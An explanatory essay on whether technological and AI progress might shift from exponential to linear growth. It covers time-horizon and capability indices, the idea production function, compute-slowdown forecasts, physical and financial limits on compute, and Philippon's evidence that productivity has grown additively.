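# Scenarios for a shift from exponential to linear technological progress

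## What is the difference between exponential and linear progress?

Technological progress is growth in what tools and methods can do, or a fall in what it costs to do it. Forecasters mostly track it with a single number for each technology, such as the transistors on a chip, the price of a solar panel, or the length of task that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can complete. Many of these numbers have improved exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year, some of them for decades, and forecasts usually assume that percentage will continue. Progress becomes linear if the number instead improves by a constant amount each year. Hardly anyone would notice the change in the first year, but the gap between the two paths would later grow wide. For AI, where some measures double within months, that would take no more than five years.

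### Level, increment, growth rate and doubling time

A savings account that starts with 100 dollars and pays simple interest of 10 dollars a year grows linearly, which economists also call additive growth. The balance is the level, and the 10 dollars are the yearly increment. The growth rate is the increment divided by the level, so it falls from 10% in the first year to 5% once the balance has reached 200 dollars. The doubling time, which is the time the level takes to double, rises from ten years for the first doubling to twenty for the second and forty for the third.

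If two accounts each start with $100, one that gains $10 a year grows linearly, and one that pays 10% compound interest grows exponentially. The second account grows at a constant rate, so it doubles every seven years or so (slightly more), and the amount it gains each year rises with the balance. The accounts hold $150 and $161 after five years, and $400 and about $1,745 after thirty.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, defines both kinds of growth for a level A over a time τ. Exponential growth multiplies A by e^(gτ), where the rate g is constant, and linear growth adds bτ to A, where the increment b is constant. He studies total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital leave unexplained, which economists treat as a measure of technology. He sets American productivity at 1 in 1947 and adds 0.025 every year. The growth rate is 2.5% at first,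 1.25% after forty years, when the level has reached 2, and 1% after sixty years. The growth rate falls in this way along any rising straight line, but data are needed to tell whether productivity has actually followed this one.

People easily mistake linear growth for a plateau because its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. An observer who watches only that rate will conclude that progress is running out. Yet each year adds as much as the year before, and there is no ceiling. Philippon's line passes 10 after 360 years and would eventually pass any higher number.

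An S-curve, unlike exponential or linear growth, has a ceiling. It starts out exponential, reaches an inflection point where its increments begin to shrink, and then levels off. It is nearly straight around the inflection point, so a few years of steady increments could be the start of a long linear stretch or the middle of an S-curve. Before the inflection point, an S-curve looks like an exponential, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation publishes its measurements of AI, gives these as reasons for not fitting an S-curve to them.

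Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises and doubling times shorten. A savings account would grow this way if the bank raised the interest rate whenever the balance went up. In sub-exponential growth, the percentage rate falls while the level keeps rising. Linear growth is one example, and many others are closer to exponential.

Costs and error rates improve by falling. A price that halves every two years is falling exponentially and never reaches zero, whereas one that drops by ten dollars every two years is falling linearly and eventually reaches zero, where the trend has to end. To compare these measures with ones that improve by rising, we can take the reciprocal, for example by using watts per dollar instead of the industry's usual dollars per watt.

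### One family of paths

A single formula covers all of these paths except the S-curve. Suppose that the first doubling takes a time T, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before it. The first n doublings together then take T + kT + k²T + … + k^(n−1)T, which adds up to T(k^n − 1)/(k − 1). Call that total t, solve for n, and raise 2 to the power n. For a level that starts at 1, the result is

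level after time t = (1 + (k − 1)t/T)^(ln 2 / ln k)

When k = 2, the exponent equals 1 and the level is 1 + t/T, a straight line. When k = 1, the formula divides by zero, but as k approaches 1 the level approaches 2^(t/T), the ordinary exponential. Values of k between 1 and 2 give growth that is slower than exponential but faster than linear, and values below 1 give growth that is faster than exponential.

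The value of k also determines how the speed of progress changes. A second doubling adds twice as much as the first and takes k times as long, so its average speed is 2/k times as high. On an exponential path (k = 1), speed doubles each time the level doubles, while on a linear path (k = 2) it stays constant. Above k = 2, the gain per unit of time shrinks, but the level still grows without limit. For example, k = 4 gives a path that grows like a square root.

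When k is below 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, T/(1 − k). The formula gives an infinite level at that point, which no real quantity can reach. A superexponential curve can therefore describe growth only for a limited period, and growth must depart from the curve before that time.

Seven months is a realistic starting value for T in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the subject, found that the length of tasks leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The entries in the table are calculated from the formula using that value and are not forecasts.

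| k | Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Length of the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | superexponential | 3.4-fold | 16-fold | 360,000-fold | 4.6 months |
| 1 | exponential | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 380-fold | 7 months |
| 1.3 | sub-exponential | 3.0-fold | 6.5-fold | 29-fold | 20 months |
| 2 | linear | 2.7-fold | 4.4-fold | 9.6-fold | 112 months |

If the starting point is tasks that take a person one hour, five years of exponential growth lead to tasks that take 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. Five years of linear growth lead to tasks that take nine and a half hours, or one long workday. The value in the superexponential row is so large because that curve reaches infinity after 70 months, only ten months past the five-year mark.

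The row for k = 1.3 deserves more attention than it usually gets. Doublings that stretch by 30% each time sound like a mild slowdown, and after one year the level is within a tenth of the exponential one. After five years more than nine-tenths of it is missing. Most of what a shift to linear growth would take away, in other words, has already gone by the time k reaches 1.3, and a forecaster who can rule out an exactly straight line has not ruled out much of the slowdown. (The family also treats the straight line rather kindly, because it grants every path the same first doubling in seven months. A line that merely kept up the speed the exponential had at the moment of the shift would reach 6.9-fold in five years, not 9.6-fold.)

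The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model of AI timelines with a parameter closely related to k, called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". METR (2026) notes that there is little data on this parameter's value, and that varying it can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### What the AI measures measure

So far the level has been a number without a meaning. For AI there are three main candidates, and they differ in kind.

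A time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success changes with the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way and is shorter. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project would finish in two hours.

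A model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks that it completes, so its horizon differs from the time it spends working. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight than for software, and METR puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

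The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. No model can score more than 100%, so a single benchmark stops being useful for comparing models once they approach that limit. The index therefore links easy and hard benchmarks through the models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as C minus D increases. With a slope of 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of about 88%, and a model one unit below has an expected score of about 27%. A computer searches for the set of capabilities and difficulties that best fits all the known scores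 together.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It could equally have chosen 30 and 50. The gap would still be 20 points, but the "growth" from one model to the other would be 67% instead of 15%. The Celsius scale also has an arbitrary zero, which is why two degrees are not twice as hot as one. We can ask whether the ECI rises by equal steps, but its percentage growth rate is meaningless, so the definition of exponential growth does not apply to it.

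The third measure is pretraining loss. Developers first train a base model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that loss should be a common yardstick because modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this training in prediction. The drawback, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out, is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

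Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity.

### The verdict depends on the scale

Taking the logarithm of a quantity turns equal multiplications into equal additions. For example, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 when counted in doublings. An exponential change in a quantity is therefore a straight line when its logarithm is plotted over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight segments to OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, and it is equally correct to describe these as two exponential declines in perplexity.

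The same thing happens with the two measures of finished models, where it causes far more confusion. A chart of time horizons in hours curves upwards, while a chart of the ECI rises steadily, from 147 for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. People cite the first chart as proof of explosive progress and the second as proof of gradual progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a long essay on AI measurement, argues that they are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes. METR's statistical model is almost the same as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. A model's horizon roughly doubles with each further 6% of METR's tasks it solves, so steady gains in the raw score become exponential growth in hours.

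The essay leans towards treating the straight line as the real rate of progress, and its best argument compares two models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update is about 1.3, compared with roughly eight from one minute to 293. The example is a little unfair because measurements this high are very uncertain (METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty). But any exponential in hours eventually produces comparisons like this.

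The essay also suggests that the time a person needs for a task may rise exponentially as the task gets harder for that person. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers at tasks taken from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable. If so, the exponential in the time-horizon chart comes from measuring tasks by human working time, and the underlying ability could be growing linearly.

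A good reply to this is that employers pay for labour by the hour. Someone who wants to know what AI can do for an economy may care about hours and very little about an abstract ability, and growth measured in hours has been exponential. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. But task length is only loosely linked to economic value. The essay cites METR's studies of programmers, in which the effect of AI tools on their speed ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain while horizons grew from about one hour to about five.

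More data could not settle whether progress is exponential or linear, since both descriptions fit the same observations equally well. The choice depends on what one wants to know. The natural scales for studying a shift from exponential to linear progress have a true zero and a unit that means something outside the test, such as hours of work, dollars or output per worker. The question hardly arises on the ECI, because that index has followed nearly straight lines during the years of fast progress.

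Pretraining loss omits part of what the other two measures capture, and changing the axis cannot correct for this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss figures hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. Measured by pretraining loss, the period looks like a plateau. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but almost entirely through the later stages of training.

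A slowdown would look different depending on the chart's axis. If time horizons began growing linearly tomorrow, with the first doubling taking seven months, they would gain the same number of hours every year. On an index that gives a fixed number of points for each doubling, the first year would be worth 1.4 doublings, the second 0.7 and the fifth 0.3. The curve would flatten as if it were approaching a ceiling, even though there was none.

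## Why would exponential progress turn linear?

A technology can improve by a constant percentage each year because every advance makes the next one easier, or because people devote exponentially more researchers, money and computers to it. The two cases look alike on a chart while these inputs keep growing, but differ once the inputs stop growing. Growth economists describe what happens then with a short equation.

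### The idea production function

The equation describes how research turns into better technology:

dA/dt = θ · L · A^φ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. L is research effort, usually measured as the number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) converts effort into progress and depends mostly on the units. The exponent φ (phi) determines how the current level of technology affects further progress. When φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers make new ones. When it is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so the same effort adds less than it used to. When it is zero, the current level has no effect.

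Suppose first that L stays constant. If φ = 1, the yearly gain is proportional to the level, which is exponential growth. If φ = 0, the gain is the same every year, which is linear growth. For anything in between, technology grows as a power of time. Starting from a level of 1, the path is

A = (1 + (1 − φ) · θ · L · t)^(1/(1 − φ))

so that φ = 0.5, for instance, gives growth with the square of time. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. This is the same family of paths as before, with k = 2^(1 − φ), and the deceptively mild k = 1.3 corresponds to a φ of about 0.62. A constant research force produces a true exponential only if φ is exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason why it should be.

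Now let research effort grow at a constant rate n. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ · L · A^(φ − 1). With φ below 1, a rising A pulls this rate down while a rising L pushes it up. The two forces balance when A^(1 − φ) grows exactly as fast as L, and that happens at a growth rate of

g = n/(1 − φ)

If technology grows faster than this rate, research effort doesn't increase fast enough to sustain the pace, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. For example, if φ = 0 and the research force expands by 5% a year, technology also ends up growing by 5% a year for as long as the hiring continues. If the research force then stops expanding, technology gains the same amount every year from that point on. Progress becomes linear even though ideas are no harder to find than before, because the exponential growth came from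 hiring more researchers.

### How much effort the exponentials have taken

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tried to measure how much of past growth came from rising research effort. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. This ratio would stay constant if φ were 1. They measure effort by dividing research and development spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

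The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doublings were steady from 1971 to 2014, but research effort rose 18-fold, so by 2014 each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. The estimated fall is 8-fold if research spending includes only the share of each firm's research that matches its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold on a broad definition.

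Farming shows a similar pattern at a slower pace. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seeds rose about 23-fold for corn and soybeans and 6-fold for wheat, while yields kept growing by around 1.5% a year. Cotton is a partial exception, since its research productivity rose slightly when research on pesticides and other crop protection is included.

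In medicine, output never grew exponentially. American life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and life expectancy for women in whichever country led the world has risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840. Even this linear progress required growing inputs. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas can get easier to find before they get harder. The yearly number of new drugs approved in the United States has shown little trend since 1970, although the industry's research effort rose 9-fold.

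Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy has halved about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

They also estimate 1 − φ for most of their cases. The table shows the values of φ these estimates imply, and the last column is calculated from φ.

| Case | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | φ | With constant effort, each doubling takes |
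|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last |
| Sales of listed US firms, three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | −0.1 | 2.1 times as long |
| US productivity, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | −2.4 | 11 times as long |
| Corn yields (seed research only), 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | −6.2 | 147 times as long |

Chips have the highest φ despite their steep fall in research productivity because chip firms expanded research very quickly and made a great deal of progress as a result. Had they held their research effort constant from some point, transistor counts would have risen about 14-fold over the next ten years instead of 32-fold, and 77-fold over twenty years instead of about 1,000-fold. That is still much faster than linear growth at the starting speed, which would have given only 4.5-fold and 8-fold increases. Only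 the row for company sales comes close to linear growth under constant effort.

The estimates in the table's lower rows are less reliable. The corn estimate rises from −6.2 to −3.5 when crop protection is included. The whole-economy figure depends on the rise in research effort, since Philippon's linear path for productivity would put φ near zero if effort had been constant. All the estimates assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, φ is higher than the table shows. Bloom and colleagues respond that even halving the growth of effort, which they consider extreme, would not reverse the trend.

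### What counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that whether research productivity has fallen depends on how ideas are counted. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but one could just as well count an idea as something that adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times the research effort. By the second count, research productivity rose 64,197-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

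These results describe the same φ, though they seem to conflict. In the idea production function, the yearly gain rose 1.16 million-fold and effort rose 18-fold, so A^φ has to account for the remaining 64,197-fold. On an exponential path the level rises by the same factor as the yearly gain, so φ is ln 64,197 divided by ln 1,155,546, or 0.79, which the table rounds to 0.8. The two sides disagree about what counts as an "idea", but that doesn't affect what happens to chips when research stops growing.

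Guzey and colleagues also point out an inconsistency. In the medical cases, Bloom and colleagues switch to counting years of life gained because life expectancy rises linearly. But they use percentage growth for crop yields and American productivity, which have also risen linearly since the middle of the twentieth century. Of the main series in their paper, only transistors grew exponentially. Bloom and colleagues reply that this helps their case, because if linear growth takes exponentially growing research, exponential growth must be harder still. Their reply seems right for the question of linear progress, since φ is below zero if sustaining linear growth takes rising effort.

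Guzey and colleagues' doubts about the measurements carry more weight. They show that four assumptions, none of them absurd, turn the 18-fold rise in chip research into a halving: excluding research unrelated to semiconductors, excluding semiconductors for other uses, and adjusting for talent moving to software and for firms becoming more bureaucratic. They do not believe the halving, but use it to show how uncertain the 18-fold figure is. They also point out that American total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Total factor productivity is therefore a poor guide to what happens in laboratories, and the table's −2.4 for the whole economy is weak evidence about any particular technology.

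Other critics dispute the benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that after 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds 32 million times as much as the first one did. On this view, needing 25 times as many researchers is no cause for alarm. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, use detailed evidence from American agriculture to dispute that research productivity is falling. The newest challenge is a study of 45 years of patents by American firms, which found that patents per unit of research input have been rising (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas*, 2026). Patents are only a rough count of ideas. Even if the finding holds, the difficulty would lie in getting growth out of ideas rather than in having them, and growth forecasters would still have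 to account for it.

### When the input is compute

In AI, the input that has grown most visibly is compute, the amount of calculation used to develop, train or run models. The compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, according to the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Training data has grown 2.6-fold a year, and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) has grown 2.4-fold.

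Developers have needed this growth in compute because the returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each equal gain in a model's score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If every tenfold increase adds ten points, exponentially growing compute adds the same number of points every year. On such a scale, AI progress has been linear all along, even though compute has grown exponentially.

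The same relationship makes task length, measured in hours, a power of compute: Y is proportional to C^γ, where Y is task length, C is compute and γ (gamma) is the exponent. If compute grows exponentially at rate g, task length grows exponentially at rate γg. If compute grows linearly, task length grows only as time to the power γ, which is a straight line when γ = 1 and a square root when γ = 0.5.

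### The compute-slowdown model

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a forecast on this idea. It assumes that a model's time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently algorithms use it. A better algorithm can achieve with one chip what an older one achieved with several.

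Whitfill and colleagues' second assumption is that algorithmic progress follows the idea production function, with experimental compute, the computation laboratories use to try out ideas, in place of researchers. By the n/(1 − φ) result, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows AI progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. They acknowledge that the assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, a runaway in which AI improves its own algorithms without needing more chips.

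They also observe that time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates up to 2025. For both to be true in this model, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, and training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

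As a check, they looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but hardly in algorithms. One shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of task length within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute goes with tasks nearly three times as long. They do not call this result decisive. It rests on two families, and the line seems to bend downwards for the largest models.

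Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which *The Information* reported in 2025. These imply that compute growth stays close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast extends the 2029–2030 growth rate to later years. It has models reaching one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon trails the 50% one, so more of its growth happens after compute growth slows.

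Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Letting γ decline, as the bend in the data suggests, has a much larger effect, increasing the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

Even the delayed path is exponential, with a longer doubling time, because compute still grows by a constant percentage after 2030. For task length to grow roughly linearly in this model, compute would have to grow by a constant amount each year. Task length would then rise as time to the power 0.45 if algorithms were frozen, or about 0.9 if they followed the proportional rule. But that rule is a shortcut for periods when compute grows exponentially, and it underestimates progress in a slowdown this deep because even a fixed budget of experiments keeps producing ideas. Using the full idea production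 function gives a power of about 1.3, assuming that twice the experiments bring twice the progress at a given level.

### How the forecast has fared

The slowdown it describes begins around 2028, so nobody can yet say whether the seven-year delay is right. The proportional rule is easier to check, and it has not had a good year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised measurements, put the growth of task length at about tenfold a year, against 3.3-fold on the old trend. Compute does not seem to have accelerated to match. Epoch AI's 2026 figure, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, has the world's AI computing capacity doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. (World capacity is only a stand-in for what one laboratory spends on research.)

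The rule could still hold if reinforcement learning explains the faster pace. Developers had been moving compute into this kind of training, and such a shift speeds up progress only until the training takes a sizeable share of total compute. The essay therefore predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise expected growth in reinforcement learning to slow by 2026. But in November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described rapid improvement.

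Compute may no longer be the only input that matters, which would be a bigger problem for the model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI looks much less impressive on real work. At 80% success, extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust the benchmark as a measure of useful work, but it does not resolve the problem for the proportional rule, which was meant to predict the benchmark.

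### What could slow compute, and when

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, but runs can't get much longer. A developer who trains for much more than six months loses out to one who starts later with better chips and algorithms. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year and expected this to fall to between 2.5-fold and threefold once runs stopped getting longer. They still expected a run of 10^29 operations by 2030, about a thousand times the size of the largest runs in 2025.

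**Power.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts on current trends, and that American building plans can support about 10. Power would then start to limit progress around the end of the decade, and probably not before. Amir (2026), in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*, describes a Gartner report that gives a similar date and names access to power as a likelier limit than silicon. Permission to build may become scarce sooner. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*.

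**Chips.** According to the safety report, production trends and known technical options would allow a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The existing trend needs only 10,000 times. Shortages can still cause problems before then. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (June 2026) described growing bottlenecks in memory and in packaging, the step that joins chips together.

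**Data.** Estimates of the usable data are too wide to show when a shortage would slow progress. Epoch AI estimates that all usable text, images, audio and video would support training runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 operations, a range that *AI Sovereignty* (2026) repeats. The low end falls just short of the run that Sevilla and Edelman expect by 2030. The high end is 2,000 times larger than that run, enough for another five or six years of fourfold annual growth. High-quality data is scarcer, and Stanford's AI100 expert panel believes that developers are already running short of it.

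**Finance** is the limit that has changed most in recent months. On 13 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of spending on AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) gives the new forecasts as $627 billion for 2027 and $796 billion for 2029, 19% and 41% below the old ones. They imply growth of about 13% a year between 2027 and 2029, down from 32% in the previous forecast. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the cuts to slower revenue growth at the AI laboratories, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres.

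So a lack of money could slow compute growth from 2027 or 2028, before a lack of power or chips would. This has not happened yet. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October said investment in American AI data centres was still accelerating.

### What could make up for it

Cheaper hardware already eases the financial limit. Most of the SemiAnalysis cut reflects lower prices, and the forecast area of silicon falls far less than the forecast spending. Falling prices would also keep compute growing exponentially on a flat budget. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, as transistor counts did under Moore's law, so would the amount of compute bought each year. Because OpenAI's compute and time horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, the proportional rule implies that task length would then double about every two years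 instead of every seven months. That would be a severe slowdown, but progress would become linear only if the price decline also faded.

Laboratories could also postpone a slowdown by training on whole clusters, where they now often use parts of them, or by buying a larger share of the world's chips. Each of these gains is available only once. The safety report cites an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the data-centre AI chips at any time. Even a company that bought all the rest would have only 2.5 to 10 times as many chips, enough to sustain fourfold annual growth for eight to twenty months.

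Better algorithms have no such obvious limit, and the AI100 panel expects the next phase of AI to rely on them, along with smaller models and more time to reason. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have made training about 3.5 times as effective each year, though their data are consistent with anything from 2 to 37 times. How much this helps depends on whether the gains would continue without more compute. If they would, halving compute growth would slow the growth of task length by only a quarter, and stopping compute growth would slow it by slightly more than half. If better algorithms depend on experiments that need compute, as in the model, halving compute growth would halve the growth of task length.

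The way laboratories spend their compute suggests that they need experiments to get new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that training uses only about a tenth of OpenAI's total research compute, and a company that could get its ideas without experiments would have little reason to divide its compute that way. However, they also cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives researchers about twice the weight of compute in producing better algorithms. Researchers make little difference to their forecast because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute. If AI systems took over research work, the pace of hiring would not limit their growth.

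## Has productivity been growing in a straight line all along?

Exponential growth can turn linear only if it was exponential to begin with, and it is doubtful that the productivity of whole economies was. Philippon argues that American total factor productivity (TFP) has risen in a straight line since about 1930. On his account, the slowdown that has puzzled economists for decades appears only because they expected TFP to grow by a constant percentage each year. If he is right, productivity growth in the world's leading economy was already linear before computers and the internet arrived, and has stayed linear since.

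### Why economists expected an exponential

Economists calculate TFP by working backwards from output. The usual formula is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours worked, and α is the weight of capital, around 0.3. Statisticians have figures for everything except A, so A is whatever number makes the two sides equal. Suppose capital and hours both rise by 10% while output rises by 12%. Then A has gone up by 1.8%. Economists read this as better technology, although it also contains better management and any mistakes in the other figures.

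A model that Robert Solow published in 1956 shows why A matters so much. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, so adding capital can't keep incomes growing, and in the long run income per head grows only as fast as technology improves. The model doesn't determine that rate, so the economist has to supply it, and a constant rate gives exponential growth. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016) traces the same kind of assumption through growth theories from 1939 onwards. Nearly all of them start from ratios, such as the share of income that people save or the output that a unit of capital yields. If those ratios are constant, the economy has to grow by a constant percentage.

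Later theories treat technology as the product of paid research, but the standard version in effect sets φ to 1 in the idea production function, because it makes the number of new products within inventors' reach proportional to the number that already exist. Philippon's alternative is φ = 0, where the supply of ideas depends on how many people there are to have them and not on past inventions. (Textbooks often go further and assume an unlimited supply of ideas at a fixed cost. He points out that, strictly speaking, somebody could then have invented the iPhone in 1900.)

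Theory can therefore accommodate either path, and the data have to decide.

### Two forecasters in 1983

The 2022 version of Philippon's paper introduces two imaginary forecasters, Daniela and George, who predict American TFP for 1984 to 2019 from the data for 1947 to 1983. Daniela fits a straight line and George fits an exponential. Up to 1983, the two fit about equally well. After that, actual productivity stays near Daniela's line, while George's curve rises further and further above it. George concludes that progress has slowed, while Daniela sees some bumps but no lasting change.

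On Daniela's line, productivity gains about 0.025 a year, which is 2.5% growth in 1947 but only 1% by 2007 because the level is higher. Actual growth fell to about that rate, so the "slowdown" George sees in the percentages is what steady linear growth would produce.

Even if TFP grew in a straight line, incomes would rise by more each year, because better technology makes more machines worth buying and the extra machines raise output again. If α is one third, output per hour is proportional to A to the power 1.5, so doubling TFP raises output per hour about 2.8-fold. Daniela's forecast, when extended to output per hour in this way, also comes closer to the actual figures than George's.

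A forecast from a single starting date could be accurate by luck, so Philippon repeated the exercise year by year. Each model updates its trend annually, giving the newest observation a weight of 5%, and then makes a new forecast. For 1947–2019, the additive model's typical error (the root mean square, as a share of average TFP) was 4.7% at ten years and 6.9% at twenty, compared with 6.4% and 11.2% for the exponential model.

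To test whether a truly exponential economy could produce such a gap by chance, Philippon simulated 5,000 exponential histories of 73 years, with the average growth and volatility of the American figures. The additive model forecast better in about a quarter of them, so comparisons of this kind call for caution. But its advantage exceeded 1.5 percentage points in only 98 histories, or 2%. All 98 were among the 2,495 in which growth happened to slow in the second half, so the false-alarm rate given a slowdown is 4%. The choice of threshold slightly favors the additive model. The actual ten-year gap is 1.6 points with a weight of 5% on new observations, but about 1.35 points, below the threshold, with the 10% weight that Philippon also tried.

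Similar comparisons favoured the additive model in all 23 countries in his main dataset. On average, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% higher than the additive model's.

### A second test, with trends that drift

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, give both models more freedom by letting the trend change a little every year. With b(t) as the yearly gain, the additive model becomes

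A(t) = A(t − 1) + b(t) + noise, where b(t) = b(t − 1) + a small shock

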